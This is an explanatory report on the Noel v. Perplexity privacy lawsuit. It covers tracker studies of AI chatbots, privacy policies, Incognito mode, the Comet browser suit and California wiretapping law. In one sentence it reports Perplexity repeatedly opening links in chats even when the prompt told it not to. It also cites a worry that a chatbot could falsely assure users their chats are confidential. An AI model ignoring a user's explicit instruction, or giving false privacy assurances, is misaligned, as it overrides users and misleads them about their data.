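The logs would help account holders only if their links also worked without signing in. Trackers left on their default settings are unlikely to have made this kind of recording in the browser, because a chat's address and title normally come from the first prompt and don't change with each new question. There is little evidence that Perplexity used the Conversions API.

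The Mountain View Voice also reported a claim that the trackers sent chat information to Meta and Google before Perplexity saw it. This could happen with an opening prompt if the browser puts the words into a web address before contacting Perplexity's server, but not with the AI's answers, because Perplexity's own systems produce them. The two claims can both be true only if they concern different parts of the conversation.

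Local News Matters gave the complaint to several chatbots and asked for their assessments. Anthropic's Claude called the "complete transcripts" claim "a very aggressive assertion" that might be hard to prove. OpenAI's ChatGPT gave a more favorable assessment, saying the complaint reflected a "genuine forensic investigation". Neither chatbot had any evidence beyond the complaint, so their assessments are weak evidence of what was sent. The two are compatible, though, because Noel's lawyers may well have recorded real requests containing real prompts and then described them too broadly.

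### What the companies allegedly did with the data

Noel alleged that Meta and Google exploited the conversations by "targeting individuals with advertising" and by reselling the data, according to Bloomberg Law. Perplexity allegedly received detailed analytics and marketing tools in return. Companies usually install trackers to learn how people use a product, improve it and find new customers, so this allegation is easier to believe than the claims about Meta and Google.

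Developer tools can't show how a company uses data, because the recording ends when the request leaves the browser. Noel's lawyers argued instead from how the companies make money. In a long section on the value of personal data, they quoted a 2014 Wired article that called data "the new oil of the digital economy" and compared Meta to an oil company that turns crude into gasoline. The comparison doesn't show that Meta used any particular conversation, or that its advertising systems could interpret a chat's title, though few people would dispute that Meta makes its money from data.

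Resale has the least support. The press accounts of the complaint identify no buyer and no sale, and Google told Ars Technica that "we don't sell personal information". Google also said it had strict policies against advertising based on sensitive information, but did not say whether its systems could recognise a medical question in a page title and discard it.

Ad targeting is more plausible, because Google Ads and DoubleClick exist to support advertising. The lawyers described DoubleClick as a tool for improving "the targeting and effectiveness of advertising campaigns". Questions about health and money are valuable to advertisers. According to PPC Land, Perplexity was preparing to sell its own ads in August 2024, and in its pitch deck it expected to charge more than $50 per thousand views, with health and finance among the target categories. Those ads were for Perplexity's own pages, so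 the deck is evidence of what such questions are worth, but it doesn't show what Meta or Google did with them.

In the liver cancer example that MediaPost quoted, Noel's lawyers used an imaginary user to explain how a prompt would reach Meta and Google. PPC Land added that such a user could later see ads for cancer clinics, alternative therapies or pain medication. Batt gave a similar example of someone telling the chatbot about an eating disorder and then seeing ads for weight-loss products on Instagram. Both are reasonable worries about targeted advertising, but neither describes something that happened to a Perplexity user.

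Noel's own chats were reportedly about tax, law and investing, and the press accounts don't mention any ad that he traced to them. His lawyers could have tested whether chats affected advertising by setting up new Facebook accounts with matching profiles, asking Perplexity about liver cancer from the browsers of half of them, and comparing the ads each group saw over the following weeks. A clear difference would have been the first direct evidence of an effect. The coverage of the complaint doesn't mention any such test.

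## What researchers measured on Perplexity and other chatbots

In the spring of 2026, at about the time Noel sued, three research teams each recorded what Perplexity and other popular chatbots sent to outside companies. One team found that Perplexity had been sending Meta the web addresses of users' conversations. The other two found no part of a Perplexity conversation going to another company, mainly because they tested later or looked for something else.

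### LeakyLM and the removal of the Meta Pixel

The LeakyLM researchers first noticed trackers in the web traffic of Perplexity and Grok, then added ChatGPT and Claude to the study. They tested the sites with and without an account, on free and paid plans, and with different cookie choices. They put off testing Google's Gemini, Microsoft's Copilot and Meta AI because their makers also run trackers. *KI-Chats geben Gesprächsdaten an Tracker weiter* (Cornelißen, 2026), an article on the German site KIberblick, dates the first results to 4 May.

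Three companies received data from Perplexity. Meta got the conversation URL and the _fbp cookie. Datadog, whose tools help developers find errors and slow pages, also got the conversation URL, plus the user's email address in readable form, the time zone and a device ID. Singular, which helps companies work out which ads bring in new users, got a hashed email and some browser and operating system details. LeakyLM's results table marks the reports to Datadog and Singular "Always", with no exception for people who refuse cookies.

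The researchers also checked who could open a conversation URL. Anyone with the address could read a guest's chat without logging in, but only the user could open a chat from a free account, unless they had chosen to share it. The same report to Meta could therefore reveal much more of a guest's chat. For example, if someone asks, "How do I file for bankruptcy without my wife knowing?", the first 30 characters end just after "bankruptcy". Meta would learn from either kind of chat that somebody was asking about bankruptcy, but for a guest's chat it would also have a working link to the rest of the question, the answer and anything that followed.

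Perplexity stopped sending conversation URLs to Meta on 3 April, three days after Noel sued, according to LeakyLM. The researchers suggest that the lawsuit was the reason, calling it "possibly" the cause in one place and "likely" in another. Their own work can't have been the cause if nobody at Perplexity knew of it, and they did not send their findings to European and British data protection authorities until 13 April. But Perplexity did know about the lawsuit, because its spokesman had already answered reporters' questions about it.

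The suit is a plausible explanation for the change, but the only evidence for it is the timing. Perplexity has not publicly explained the change, and 3 April may be just the day the researchers noticed the tracker was gone. A company accused of misusing a tracker also has good reason to switch it off whether or not the accusation is true. The removal is consistent with the Pixel having been on the site but does not show what it had sent, so the researchers overstated its significance when they described it as independent corroboration of their findings.

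According to LeakyLM's timeline, systematic testing began after the Meta Pixel was removed from Perplexity. The finding about Meta therefore comes from the team's first look at Perplexity's traffic, before they began systematically varying accounts and cookie choices. On Grok and Claude, they found that the Pixel ran only after a visitor had accepted non-essential cookies. They report no such condition for Perplexity, and the Pixel was gone before they could have tested for one.

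### One question on 20 chatbots

Jazlan and colleagues created a new account on each of 20 popular chatbots, including Perplexity, and gave each one the prompt "pregnancy test near me". They recorded everything Chrome sent from when the page loaded until the chatbot finished replying. They then decoded and decompressed the data and searched it for the prompt, single keywords such as "pregnancy", and the chat's title, URL and ID number. They also searched for the test account's name and email address, including hashed versions of both.

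Seventeen of the 20 chatbots sent data to at least one third party, and the team counted 47 companies receiving it. The exceptions were Gemini, Meta AI and Duck.ai, the first two partly because of how the researchers defined a third party. Gemini's pages send reports to Google Analytics, for example, but the researchers did not count Google as a third party there because it owns both services.

The paper's other main finding is that 15 chatbots shared conversation URLs or chat IDs with third parties. The detailed results show that all 15 shared an ID, but only ten shared the full URL. The 15 include Gemini, which contacted no third parties according to the same paper, so 14 looks like the right number.

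Perplexity is not among the 15. Its site sent Singular a hashed email and the value of the pplx.visitor-id cookie, but the researchers did not record any outside company receiving the prompt, a keyword from it, the conversation URL or the chat's ID. Only two other chatbots, Mistral's Le Chat and the model-switching service OpenRouter, contacted third parties without exposing any chat ID.

The question "Pregnancy test near me" is 22 characters long, so it fits within the 30 or so characters that Perplexity puts in a chat's address. If the site had sent that address to an outside company, the search for "pregnancy" should have found it, even with hyphens between the words.

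It was still only one session. The paper's summary table is also incomplete. It shows no exposure of the prompt for two smaller chatbots, SeaArt and ChatOn, although according to the text, Microsoft's replay tool received the exact prompt from both. A blank for Perplexity in the same table is therefore good evidence, but not proof, that nothing leaked in that session.

### Forty-two platforms in May

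Bekos and colleagues tested more services and did more on each. Between 6 and 20 May, working from the eastern United States, they studied 25 general chatbots and 17 specialist ones for education, health and law. On most of the general chatbots they registered twice, once with a Gmail address and once with an address on their own mail server. They asked about the weather in a city, opened a new chat to ask for a dentist in one of its neighbourhoods, then switched between the two chats. They accepted cookies whenever prompted.

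Twenty-one of the 42 platforms sent conversation titles to trackers, and nine of those also sent the user's exact prompt. The specialist services did no better than the general ones. Some health chatbots passed on a message about feeling anxious and sleeping badly, and legal chatbots passed on questions that discussed the user's immigration status. Google and Meta each received titles or prompts from eight of the general chatbots.

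Perplexity was one of the 25 general chatbots, and it is not on the paper's list of the 21 that leaked. In one way this is stronger evidence in its favour than the California result, because the Stony Brook team went back to older chats, which is when trackers most often pick up titles. Jazlan and his co-authors stopped recording after the first reply.

It is weaker in another way, because the Stony Brook researchers searched for complete prompts and complete titles, not for conversation URLs. They noticed the problem on You.com only because that service put the whole prompt in the address. Their search would have missed a Perplexity address containing the first 30 characters of a longer question about dentists.

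The researchers also didn't report whether Perplexity shared its users' email addresses. This doesn't conflict with the finding about Singular. They reported on emails only for platforms that had also leaked a title or a prompt, since they wanted to know whether a company could connect the two.

### Why only LeakyLM found Perplexity's conversation URLs

The main differences between the three studies are these.

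| | LeakyLM | Jazlan and colleagues | Bekos and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| When they tested Perplexity | Before 3 April for Meta, and again from April | Probably April | 6 to 20 May |
| Type of account | Guest, free and paid | New account | Free accounts, plus a guest session where the site allowed one |
| What they searched for | Conversation URLs, titles, emails and cookies | Prompts, keywords, titles, conversation URLs, chat IDs, names and emails | Whole prompts, whole titles and emails |
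| Which recipients they counted | Trackers, including monitoring tools | Any company with a different owner from the chatbot's | Advertising, analytics and behaviour-tracking companies |
| Would they have noticed a URL with a shortened question? | Yes | Yes | Probably not |

The dates are enough to explain the difference in the Meta results. Jazlan and his co-authors don't say exactly when they ran their sessions, but they accessed most of their cited web pages in late April. If they tested Perplexity at about that time, the Meta Pixel had been gone for weeks. The Stony Brook team started even later. Neither result counts against LeakyLM's finding that Meta had received conversation URLs earlier in the year.

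Datadog is harder to explain, because LeakyLM reported that Datadog was still receiving the URLs after Meta had stopped. The California team would have counted Datadog as a third party, as it did on Claude. The type of account can't be the reason either, because LeakyLM recorded Datadog receiving users' email addresses, so those users must have been signed in, as the California researchers were.

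Another possibility is that Perplexity changed its Datadog settings between the two tests. It may also have sent the reports through its own web address. The California team saw this on ChatGPT, where requests with Datadog's data fields went to chatgpt.com, and it classed them as internal traffic. Or Datadog's script may have sent its report shortly after the reply finished, when the researchers were no longer recording. The published results don't show which of these explanations is right.

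A larger study by the LeakyLM team suggests a change. *Prompt like a Butterfly, Sting like a Tracker* (Oliveira, Sanchez and colleagues, 2026) tested the web versions of nine chatbots, and the Android apps of the eight that had one, in Spain in May. Cornelißen reports that the web versions of ChatGPT and Claude sent conversation IDs to Datadog, but does not mention Perplexity's. Five of the nine web versions still sent conversation URLs to at least one tracker. In *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok*, a report for the technology site Notebookcheck, Zahn names those three chatbots among the five but does not name the other two, so Perplexity could be one of them.

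### What the larger study found on Perplexity

In May, Perplexity was still sending hashed emails to Singular, and anyone with the link could still open guests' chats. LeakyLM's FAQ says guest chats were public "until" Perplexity removed the Meta Pixel, but this looks like a mistake, because removing a tracker changes who receives a link but not who can open it.

Zahn reports that the Android app, which neither university team had examined, sent the text that users typed to Wingify, a company that helps developers compare versions of a product. This is the most important new result, and the clearest evidence in any of the studies that an outside company received more of Perplexity users' own words than the opening words in a web address. Noel's complaint was about Meta and Google, and the press accounts of it don't mention Wingify. A testing company may well handle such text only on Perplexity's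 behalf, and Zahn does not report what Wingify did with it.

The study also bears on Noel's claim that the app reported to Google through Firebase. The researchers found Firebase in all eight Android apps, according to *6 of 9 AI chatbots pass chat titles or links to trackers* (Rijo, 2026), published by PPC Land. Its presence alone is weak support for his claim, because Firebase doesn't report the text of a chat by default.

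Perplexity's app could also have shared data through the web pages it displays, since ordinary web trackers can run on them. Rijo reports that 91 percent of the separate internet addresses the app contacted came from such pages, and the rest from the app's own code. Some of this traffic probably came from other companies' sites, though, because Perplexity's answers link to their sources and users can open them without leaving the app.

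Rijo reports that Oliveira and colleagues analysed each combination of settings only once because pilot runs had given the same result every time. One run is reasonable for a site that treats all visitors alike, but companies use services such as Wingify to show different people different versions of a product, so another user's app might have behaved differently.

### Whether anyone read the chats

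LeakyLM reported no evidence in May that trackers were reading conversations, and Zahn reports that this was still the researchers' position in October. They had meanwhile tested for it by placing links in chats to see whether anyone visited them. On Grok, the links received 70 visits from 70 IP addresses in 14 countries over the following hours and days, according to Cornelißen. On Perplexity, the visits came from Perplexity itself, which opened the links repeatedly, even when the prompt told it not to.

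The experiment does not show whether Meta opened any Perplexity guest's chat before April. The team ran it in May, which was too late to detect this because Meta had not received Perplexity's conversation URLs for at least four weeks. The experiment could also have missed a company that read a chat, since the company might have copied the text without following the links in it.

This gap is the basis for the main criticism of LeakyLM. In a blog post also titled *LeakyLM*, ndurner argues that the report is "framed more dramatically than its strongest evidence supports". The blogger points out that only Grok and some Perplexity chats leaked links to pages that outsiders could open. ChatGPT and Claude sent out links that didn't work for anyone else, along with titles, cookies and email addresses. The blogger calls this a privacy concern, but not a leak of conversations in the ordinary sense.

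The criticism is partly fair. The project's full title, *AI Assistants Are Leaking Your Conversations*, suggests that all four services were leaking whole chats to outsiders. Some of the supporting material is also imprecise. IMDEA Networks' press statement of 6 May 2026, *Your conversations with AI may not be as private as you think*, quotes one of the researchers as saying that Grok and Perplexity "send" conversation URLs to trackers such as the Meta Pixel, but Perplexity had stopped sending them to Meta a month earlier. The project's FAQ also lists Google and TikTok among the recipients of data from the four chatbots, without specifying which chatbots send data to which company. The project's detailed results list neither Google nor TikTok as a recipient of Perplexity's data.

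But the blogger separates content from other data too sharply. Google learns what the user asked from a title such as "Sertraline safety during pregnancy", even if it can't open the chat. The criticism also does little to weaken the finding that matters most to Noel's case, since the blogger accepts that some Perplexity links could have given a tracker access to the conversation.

### How the measurements bear on Noel's allegations

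Noel's claim about guests has the best support. LeakyLM found, as he had alleged, that Meta received conversation URLs from Perplexity and that a guest's URL opened the whole chat. The researchers also found the Pixel running until about the time he sued. This fits his suggestion that the tracking was continuing, and it means the sharing with Meta did not stop on 4 February, the end of his class period.

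The evidence only partly supports his claim that the trackers passed on the entire first question. The address that LeakyLM describes holds about 30 characters of it, enough for a short question but not for most long ones. Nobody recorded Perplexity's website sending the rest as text, or sending later questions or the AI's answers. The researchers don't report testing whether clicks on Perplexity's suggested questions reached Meta or Google.

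Noel alleged that Perplexity shared users' email addresses with Meta and Google, but researchers found them going to two companies he did not sue. Two teams found a hashed email address going to Singular, and LeakyLM found a readable one going to Datadog. If LeakyLM is right, Datadog had a user's email address and conversation URL together, which identifies a person more directly than the _fbp cookie that Meta received.

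These studies give the least support to the case against Google. LeakyLM lists no Google service as a recipient of Perplexity's conversation URLs, and neither university team found Google receiving a prompt or title from Perplexity. But those teams tested after Noel sued, and Perplexity could have changed its Google trackers when it removed Meta's. His lawyers' recordings predate that removal, so they may show something the later tests could not.

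None of these measurements dates from early in the period that Noel wanted to cover, which began on 7 December 2022. They can't show when the Pixel was installed, whether it ran without interruption, whether Perplexity's addresses always contained the user's words, or whether guests' links always opened without a login. Sites change these things often. While the Stony Brook team was still working on its paper, ChatGPT and Grok both removed trackers that had been collecting conversation titles.

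The results from test accounts are also hard to generalize to the American public. The IMDEA researchers work in Madrid, and European privacy law requires consent for many trackers that American sites can load immediately. Visitors in the United States may therefore have encountered more trackers on Perplexity than the researchers did, but nobody published a comparison.

Old copies of Perplexity's pages in web archives might show when the Pixel's code first appeared, but not what it sent from a particular chat. Nobody can now repeat the test on the live site, so a court would need recordings made before April 2026, or the reports that Meta stored, to see what was sent.

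## What users were told about privacy

A company can often use trackers lawfully if it tells visitors about them and the visitors agree. Batt notes that many of Noel's claims therefore depended on what Perplexity had told its users.

### The help page and the privacy policy

Perplexity's simplest statement was in *What data does Perplexity collect about me?*, a help page by Gomez that was online in January 2026. She wrote that the company stores personal information when someone creates an account, "but we do not sell your data". She also wrote that it does not "sell, trade, or share" personal information with third parties, "except as outlined in our policy". Her examples of companies that might receive data were suppliers that send emails, process payments or handle customer support.

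The exception makes this assurance depend on the privacy policy, so the sentence was literally true if the policy allowed sharing with advertising companies. Even so, a reader would probably not guess from it that Meta might receive the address of a chat. Users could turn off a setting called AI Data Usage, which stops Perplexity from training its models on their searches. Gomez does not suggest that this setting affected trackers.

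California's consumer privacy law defines selling data to include exchanging it for something of value other than money. It defines sharing as passing data on for advertising based on what a person does across different sites. Noel alleged that Perplexity received advertising and analytics benefits for its users' data. If he had proved this, the statement "we do not sell your data" would have been hard to defend under the law's definition of selling, unless Meta and Google had agreed to use the data only on Perplexity's behalf.

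Perplexity's privacy policy changed shortly before Noel sued. Intentional Intelligence's blog review *Perplexity.ai Terms and Conditions/Privacy Policy Review* (30 March 2026) gives the new policy's effective date as 5 February 2026, the day after Noel's class period ended. His lawyers have not explained why they chose that end date, but it was probably because of the new policy, which may have disclosed enough to weaken the claims of people who used the site later. This would also explain why they ended the period even though they say the tracking was still going on.

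If so, the text Perplexity replaced matters most, because the people Noel wanted to represent could not have agreed in 2024 to wording that took effect in 2026.

Terms.Law, a site that reviews companies' legal terms, examined the newer policy as it stood by July 2026. It found that Perplexity could share users' data with advertising partners, affiliates, service providers, business partners, auditors, lawyers, law enforcement and any company negotiating to buy Perplexity. A table in the policy links four kinds of data to targeted advertising: identifiers, commercial information, internet activity and geolocation. "Internet activity" is a standard category in California law that includes browsing and search history, so it could cover a chat's address, though few users would take the term to include the opening words of a question about cancer.

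Such vague wording is common. Jazlan and colleagues compared the policies of all 20 chatbots in their study with the traffic they had recorded. Every policy disclosed some uses of data, such as analytics, advertising or debugging, but eight described only types of recipient and named none of the companies the researchers had seen receiving data. The policies for Claude and OpenRouter named many of the companies. Those for ChatOn, SeaArt and Genspark named some but left out Microsoft Clarity, which was receiving conversation text. A partial list can mislead readers more than a vague description, because they may assume the list is complete.

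### Whether users would have seen the policy

Noel alleged that visitors could not get from Perplexity's landing page to any terms or privacy policy, according to Batt. The complaint said the web app had no link to the policy and Perplexity did not ask people to accept it before using the service, according to Android Authority's *Perplexity 'Incognito' chats might not be so private, lawsuit claims* (2026).

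If Noel was right, a guest could ask a question and read the answer without ever learning that Perplexity had a privacy policy. Account holders at least went through a sign-up process, where many companies state that the user accepts their terms, but the press accounts do not describe what Perplexity showed at that step. Noel had used the service both as a guest and with an account, so Perplexity might have argued that he learned of the policy when he registered.

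Even a notice on the sign-up page may not be enough. Bot Mutiny's *Class Action Says Perplexity's Comet Browser Sent Page URLs* (2026), mainly about a later suit against Perplexity, mentions a ruling in a dispute over automatic renewals of SuperGrok, a paid plan for xAI's chatbot Grok. The judge refused to send the dispute to private arbitration because the notice about the terms of service on Grok's sign-up page was not conspicuous enough. A court could also consider whether notice of a privacy policy was conspicuous enough.

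Google left it to businesses such as Perplexity to inform users. But Android Authority reported that Noel had accused Google and Meta of failing to enforce their own rules.

Some people may ask a chatbot whether their conversation is private. Batt warns that it might wrongly tell them that everything they write is confidential, and that it is uncertain what legal consequences a company would face for acting against that assurance. The press accounts don't suggest that this happened to Noel.

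### What Incognito mode promised

Perplexity offered Incognito mode to account holders. According to the complaint, as Batt quotes it, a message told users "You're incognito" and said that their threads (Perplexity's name for chats) "won't save to your history and expire after 24 hours". RWC Pulse also quotes the phrase "anonymous threads".

Noel called the mode a "sham". He alleged that prompts still went to Meta and Google in real time, along with email addresses and other identifiers, and that the message did not mention this.

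Perplexity's lawyers could have argued that the message was about storage. Perplexity could have kept a chat out of the user's history and deleted it after a day, as promised, even with the Meta Pixel running throughout. Private browser windows also keep a visit out of the user's history without hiding it from the website, so someone familiar with them might not expect more from a chatbot's private mode.

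That argument is weaker for the promise that chats "expire". A user could reasonably take this to mean that the conversation would no longer exist after 24 hours, but Perplexity could not delete Meta's copy of the opening words. If Perplexity deleted the chat on time, a link to it would presumably stop working the next day, but the words in the link would still be readable.

"Anonymous" is the hardest word for Perplexity to explain, because it describes identity rather than storage. The company could say it meant only that a chat was not attached to the user's account, but sending the user's email address to Meta with the prompt would contradict even that. Noel's case about Incognito mode therefore depended heavily on the claim that Perplexity shared email addresses. That claim has little independent support, since no research team recorded Perplexity sending them to Meta or Google.

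Batt thinks the Incognito allegation gave Noel another basis for his deceit claim. Deceit in California includes stating true facts that are likely to mislead because the speaker leaves out another fact. Noel's lawyers could have accepted that the chats disappeared on schedule and still argued that the message misled people. That argument is reasonable because people turn on such a mode for the questions they most want to keep private.

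But that claim would normally have required Noel to show that he relied on what Perplexity told him. Press accounts don't report whether he ever turned on Incognito mode, and he excluded paying subscribers from his class.

Noel also sued under California's consumer protection law. Batt thinks such laws can be used against companies whose products don't work as advertised. She cites a $375 million judgment against Meta in New Mexico, which was based on Meta's public misrepresentations about whether its platforms were safe for children.

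### What private modes sent in April 2026

Jazlan and colleagues also tested private chats, which seven of their 20 chatbots offered: ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Grok, Perplexity, Qwen and Mistral's Le Chat. The researchers repeated their question about pregnancy tests in each private mode and found no prompt, chat address, email or other data about the chat's content or the user's identity going to any third party.

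They also counted each pairing of a chatbot with an outside web domain it contacted. The total fell from 178 in ordinary chats to 13 in private ones. The number of companies behind those domains fell from 47 to three: Datadog, Google and the map provider Mapbox.

The drop from 178 to 13 exaggerates the effect of private modes, because the first number covers all 20 chatbots and the second only seven. The average per chatbot fell from about nine domains to about two. This also overstates the effect, since some of the most heavily tracked services, such as SeaArt and Genspark, had no private mode and raised only the first average. A fair test would compare ordinary and private chats on the same seven chatbots.

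In the ordinary chat, Perplexity's site sent a hashed email and a visitor ID to Singular. In Incognito mode, it still contacted at least one of the other three companies, but not Singular. Incognito mode seems to have reduced tracking in that session, although Perplexity's message promised only that chats would stay out of the history and expire.

However, the researchers started recording ordinary chats when the page began to load, and private chats only when the private session began, so that they would not count traffic from the ordinary page. If Perplexity had sent Singular the email address while that page was loading, the private recording would have missed it, even though a real user has to load the page too.

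The notices companies show when someone opens a private chat mostly cover how long they keep the chat, whether they train models on it and whether it affects later answers. The study found less tracking in these modes, even though the notices did not present them as protection against tracking. Perplexity's message followed the usual pattern, which helps it a little on the question of what users could reasonably expect. The lower tracking also helps Noel, because it suggests that other companies can keep prompts and identities away from trackers in a mode they call private.

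None of this shows what Incognito mode did before Noel sued. The researchers probably ran their tests in late April, more than three weeks after Perplexity had removed the Meta Pixel. Incognito mode may always have blocked the Pixel, or the Pixel may have run in Incognito mode, as Noel alleged, until Perplexity took it off the whole site. The tests would have produced the same clean result in either case. Perplexity could also have changed Incognito mode after the news coverage of the lawsuit, much of which focused on that feature.

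A recording of an Incognito chat from before 3 April would be better evidence, and Noel's lawyers may have one. Perplexity's old source code could also show whether the site loaded the Pixel when a user turned the mode on.

### Perplexity's own advertising

Noel alleged that Perplexity profited from the trackers. During part of his class period, the company was also trying to build an advertising business. On 12 November 2024, it announced a test of sponsored follow-up questions and paid media next to its answers, according to PPC Land. The advertising agencies Universal McCann and PMG took part. Perplexity said it would not share personal information with advertisers and that advertising would not influence the content of its answers.

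PPC Land points out that the alleged tracking would be in tension with Perplexity's assurance about personal information but would not quite break it. Noel alleged that users' chats went to Meta and Google, which run the systems that other advertisers use to reach people. He did not allege that Perplexity's own advertisers received them. Users who read the assurance would probably not have drawn that distinction.

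Perplexity's head of advertising left in August 2025 after nine months, and in October the company said it had stopped taking new advertisers, according to the market research firm EMARKETER. In early 2026 executives told the Financial Times that advertising could damage users' trust. The Decoder's *Perplexity pulls advertising from its search engine, calling itself an "accuracy business"* reports that the company began removing ads in late 2025 and had since dropped them, relying instead on subscriptions at $20 to $200 a month. Campaign Asia's *Perplexity pulls the plug on ads, citing trust concerns for AI*, which draws on the same Financial Times report, reports that the programme would wind down by the end of 2026. Perplexity may have stopped selling ads well before the last campaigns were due to end.

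Perplexity's retreat from showing ads does little to disprove the benefit Noel alleged. A company that makes its money from subscriptions can use the Meta Pixel to learn which of its Facebook and Instagram ads bring in customers, even if it shows no ads on its own pages. That may also explain why the newer privacy policy lists advertising partners even though the company was giving up on showing ads.

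### The lawsuit over the Comet browser

In May 2025, Perplexity's chief executive, Aravind Srinivas, said on a podcast that the company intended to use its forthcoming browser, Comet, to follow what people did across the internet and build profiles for advertising, PPC Land reports. Comet came out that July and is now the subject of Libiran v. Perplexity, the suit that Sean Libiran and Megan Martin filed on 27 November 2026.

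Their case concerns a switch labelled "Comet Assistant" in the browser's privacy settings. According to the text beside it, quoted by Faisal, the switch lets Comet "access your browser history", move around the web and use websites. The switch is on by default and, according to the complaint, is the only control Perplexity offers over the browser's access to a user's history. Below it, Perplexity assures users that "Comet sends data to Perplexity only when necessary to complete your request."

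Libiran and Martin allege that turning the switch off did not stop Comet from sending Perplexity the full address of every page they opened. Bot Mutiny describes how this allegedly works. Comet comes with several extensions (small programs that add functions to a browser), which Perplexity installs and updates automatically. One extension monitors the active tab and passes each new address to a second extension, which sends it to Perplexity's servers with a device ID and a visitor ID. This allegedly happens even if the user never opens Comet's AI assistant, and it stops in a tab only when the user starts a conversation with the assistant there.

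According to the complaint, Perplexity appears to use the addresses to prepare suggested prompts for the assistant's side panel, such as "Summarize this article". The plaintiffs argue that this cannot justify sending the addresses while the panel is closed and nobody can see a suggestion. Despite Srinivas's remarks about advertising, the press accounts don't mention any allegation that Perplexity used these addresses to target ads.

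A page's address sometimes contains search terms, passwords or account numbers, according to Chen. Libiran says he used Comet for online banking and to look up symptoms and medicines. Martin says she used it to deal with the child welfare system and to research custody proceedings. Their lawyers call the switch "worse than offering no privacy at all", because it led people to believe that their browsing was private.

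The case overlaps with Noel's in its subject and some of its legal claims, but the facts are quite different.

| | Noel v. Perplexity | Libiran v. Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Product | AI search site and app | Comet browser |
| Data allegedly sent | Prompts, chat addresses and identifiers | Addresses of all pages visited, with device and visitor IDs |
| Alleged recipient | Meta and Google | Perplexity itself |
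| Main promise at issue | Incognito chats leave no history and expire after 24 hours | Comet sends data only when a request requires it |
| Plaintiffs | One citizen of Utah | Two Californians |

Libiran and Martin do not allege any transfer to Meta or Google, so their case can't support Noel's claims about those companies. Perplexity's role is also different. Noel objected that outsiders were listening in on chats with Perplexity, while Libiran alleges that Perplexity was the outsider when he visited his bank's website.

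Libiran and Martin can cite a clearer promise than Noel could. They complain about what Comet sends to Perplexity, and the text below the switch is about that. Noel had to argue that a message about history and expiry implied something about tracking. Perplexity could still answer that the switch controls what the assistant may do with stored history, not whether the browser reports the page currently on screen. That would fit the label "Comet Assistant", but it would not explain the assurance below it.

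As Californians, the two plaintiffs can also represent the smaller California class they propose, which Noel could not. Their main class covers people across the United States who turned the switch off and then browsed without opening the assistant. According to the complaint, this class has "many thousands" of members. The plaintiffs bring five claims under federal and California wiretapping law and California's privacy protections, and they ask the court to order Perplexity to stop the transfers and delete the data. They accuse Perplexity of breaking explicit promises, but Bot Mutiny's list of the five claims does not include deceit.

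The filing gives a detailed technical account, but Bot Mutiny notes that it includes no independent test results and does not identify the versions of Comet it describes. IBTimes UK's *Perplexity Sued for Allegedly Tracking Users' Website Visits* (2026) presents the case as a test of whether privacy controls in AI browsers clearly limit what developers receive. Outside researchers could check the central allegation by turning the switch off, visiting a page with an unusual address and recording what Comet sends. The test would be best done soon, because Perplexity can change the extensions at any time without the user doing anything.

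## How the wiretapping and privacy claims would be tested

Noel's 14 claims drew on eight areas of law. Two were wiretapping statutes: CIPA, which California passed in 1967, and the federal Electronic Communications Privacy Act (ECPA). He also relied on the right to privacy in California's constitution, the state's Unfair Competition Law, and its Comprehensive Computer Data Access and Fraud Act (CDAFA), which prohibits unauthorised access to computers and data. The remaining claims were for deceit, negligence and unjust enrichment, which means keeping a benefit that fairly belongs to someone else. Batt notes that lawyers often add general claims like these to privacy suits.

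The CIPA claim was potentially the most valuable, because the act lets people sue for a fixed sum without proving financial loss. Its outcome was also hard to predict, because federal trial judges in California disagree about how the act applies to websites and their rulings do not bind one another. The random assignment of the case to Judge Chhabria therefore mattered a great deal, since he had rejected a similar claim over the Meta Pixel less than six months earlier.

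That claim came from a woman who sued as Jane Doe. She was diagnosed with anorexia in 2021 and visited the website of Eating Recovery Center, a treatment company, in June 2022. She began seeing the company's ads on Facebook the same day. The company had installed the Pixel on its site with the default settings, while promising visitors there that communications were "100% confidential". Judge Chhabria of the US District Court for the Northern District of California ended her CIPA claim on 17 October 2025, after both sides had produced their evidence. In his ruling, *Doe v. Eating Recovery Center LLC* (2025), he called CIPA's language "a total mess" and asked the state Legislature to rewrite it.

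### What section 631 prohibits

Most CIPA tracker lawsuits over the content of messages rely on section 631(a), which has four clauses. One prohibits tapping telegraph and telephone lines, and courts have generally not applied it to the internet. The reading clause covers anyone who, without the consent of everyone in a conversation, "reads, or attempts to read, or to learn the contents or meaning" of a message while it is "in transit". The use clause covers anyone who uses information obtained that way, and the aiding clause covers anyone who helps.

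Perplexity could hardly have eavesdropped on messages that users sent to it. The natural case under section 631 was therefore that Meta and Google broke the reading and use clauses, and that Perplexity broke the aiding clause by installing their trackers. The use and aiding claims both depend on the reading claim, because if Meta and Google did not break the reading clause, they had no unlawfully obtained information to use, and Perplexity had not helped them do anything the section prohibits.

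Some judges doubt that section 631 should apply to websites at all. In July 2025 Judge Jay Bybee of the Ninth Circuit wrote separately in Gutierrez v. Converse that California had not updated section 631(a) for new technology since 1967, and that courts should not do so themselves. Plaintiffs often cite Javier v. Assurance IQ, a 2022 appeals ruling, to argue that the section applies to the internet. Bybee pointed out that Javier was unpublished and so did not bind other courts, according to the National Law Review's *No Wire, No Violation*.

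But Judge Bybee was discussing a different clause from the one that matters for trackers, as the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 690 (Caballero)* (2026) notes. The committee's analysis of this bill to amend CIPA treats it as settled that the reading clause covers online messages. Meta or Google could have raised Judge Bybee's doubts on appeal, but probably would not have persuaded a trial judge with them.

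### Whether a chat's address or title counts as "contents"

Under both CIPA and ECPA, the contents of a message are "any information concerning the substance, purport, or meaning" of it. The sender's identity and location do not count. The Ninth Circuit has held that a web address containing a search term can count as contents, but one that only identifies a page or a user does not.

Noel would probably have won this point. Judge Chhabria ruled that the addresses in Jane Doe's case were contents because they showed that she had read about anorexia and looked at treatment options and locations. In an earlier case about the Pixel on hospital websites, another judge reached the same conclusion about addresses containing words like "colitis". Website owners had written the words in those addresses, whereas the opening words in a Perplexity address come from the user, which makes them closer to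 a search term.

The defendants' best reply would have been that many of these addresses reveal very little. For example, an address that stops after "What is the best treatment for" does not name a disease. A court might have had to examine the chats one by one. That would also have helped the defendants oppose a class action, because the members of a class need to have important questions in common. The defendants could also have argued that a chat's title is not the user's message, because Perplexity's software writes it. That argument is weaker, because the definition includes any information about a message's meaning, and a title summarizes the message.

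The links to guests' chats are a harder problem. Noel could have argued that anyone who receives a working link to a conversation has obtained the conversation. Meta could have replied that it learned only the words in the link unless someone opened the link. The rulings on hospital and clinic websites don't settle this, because the links in those cases led to pages anyone could already read.

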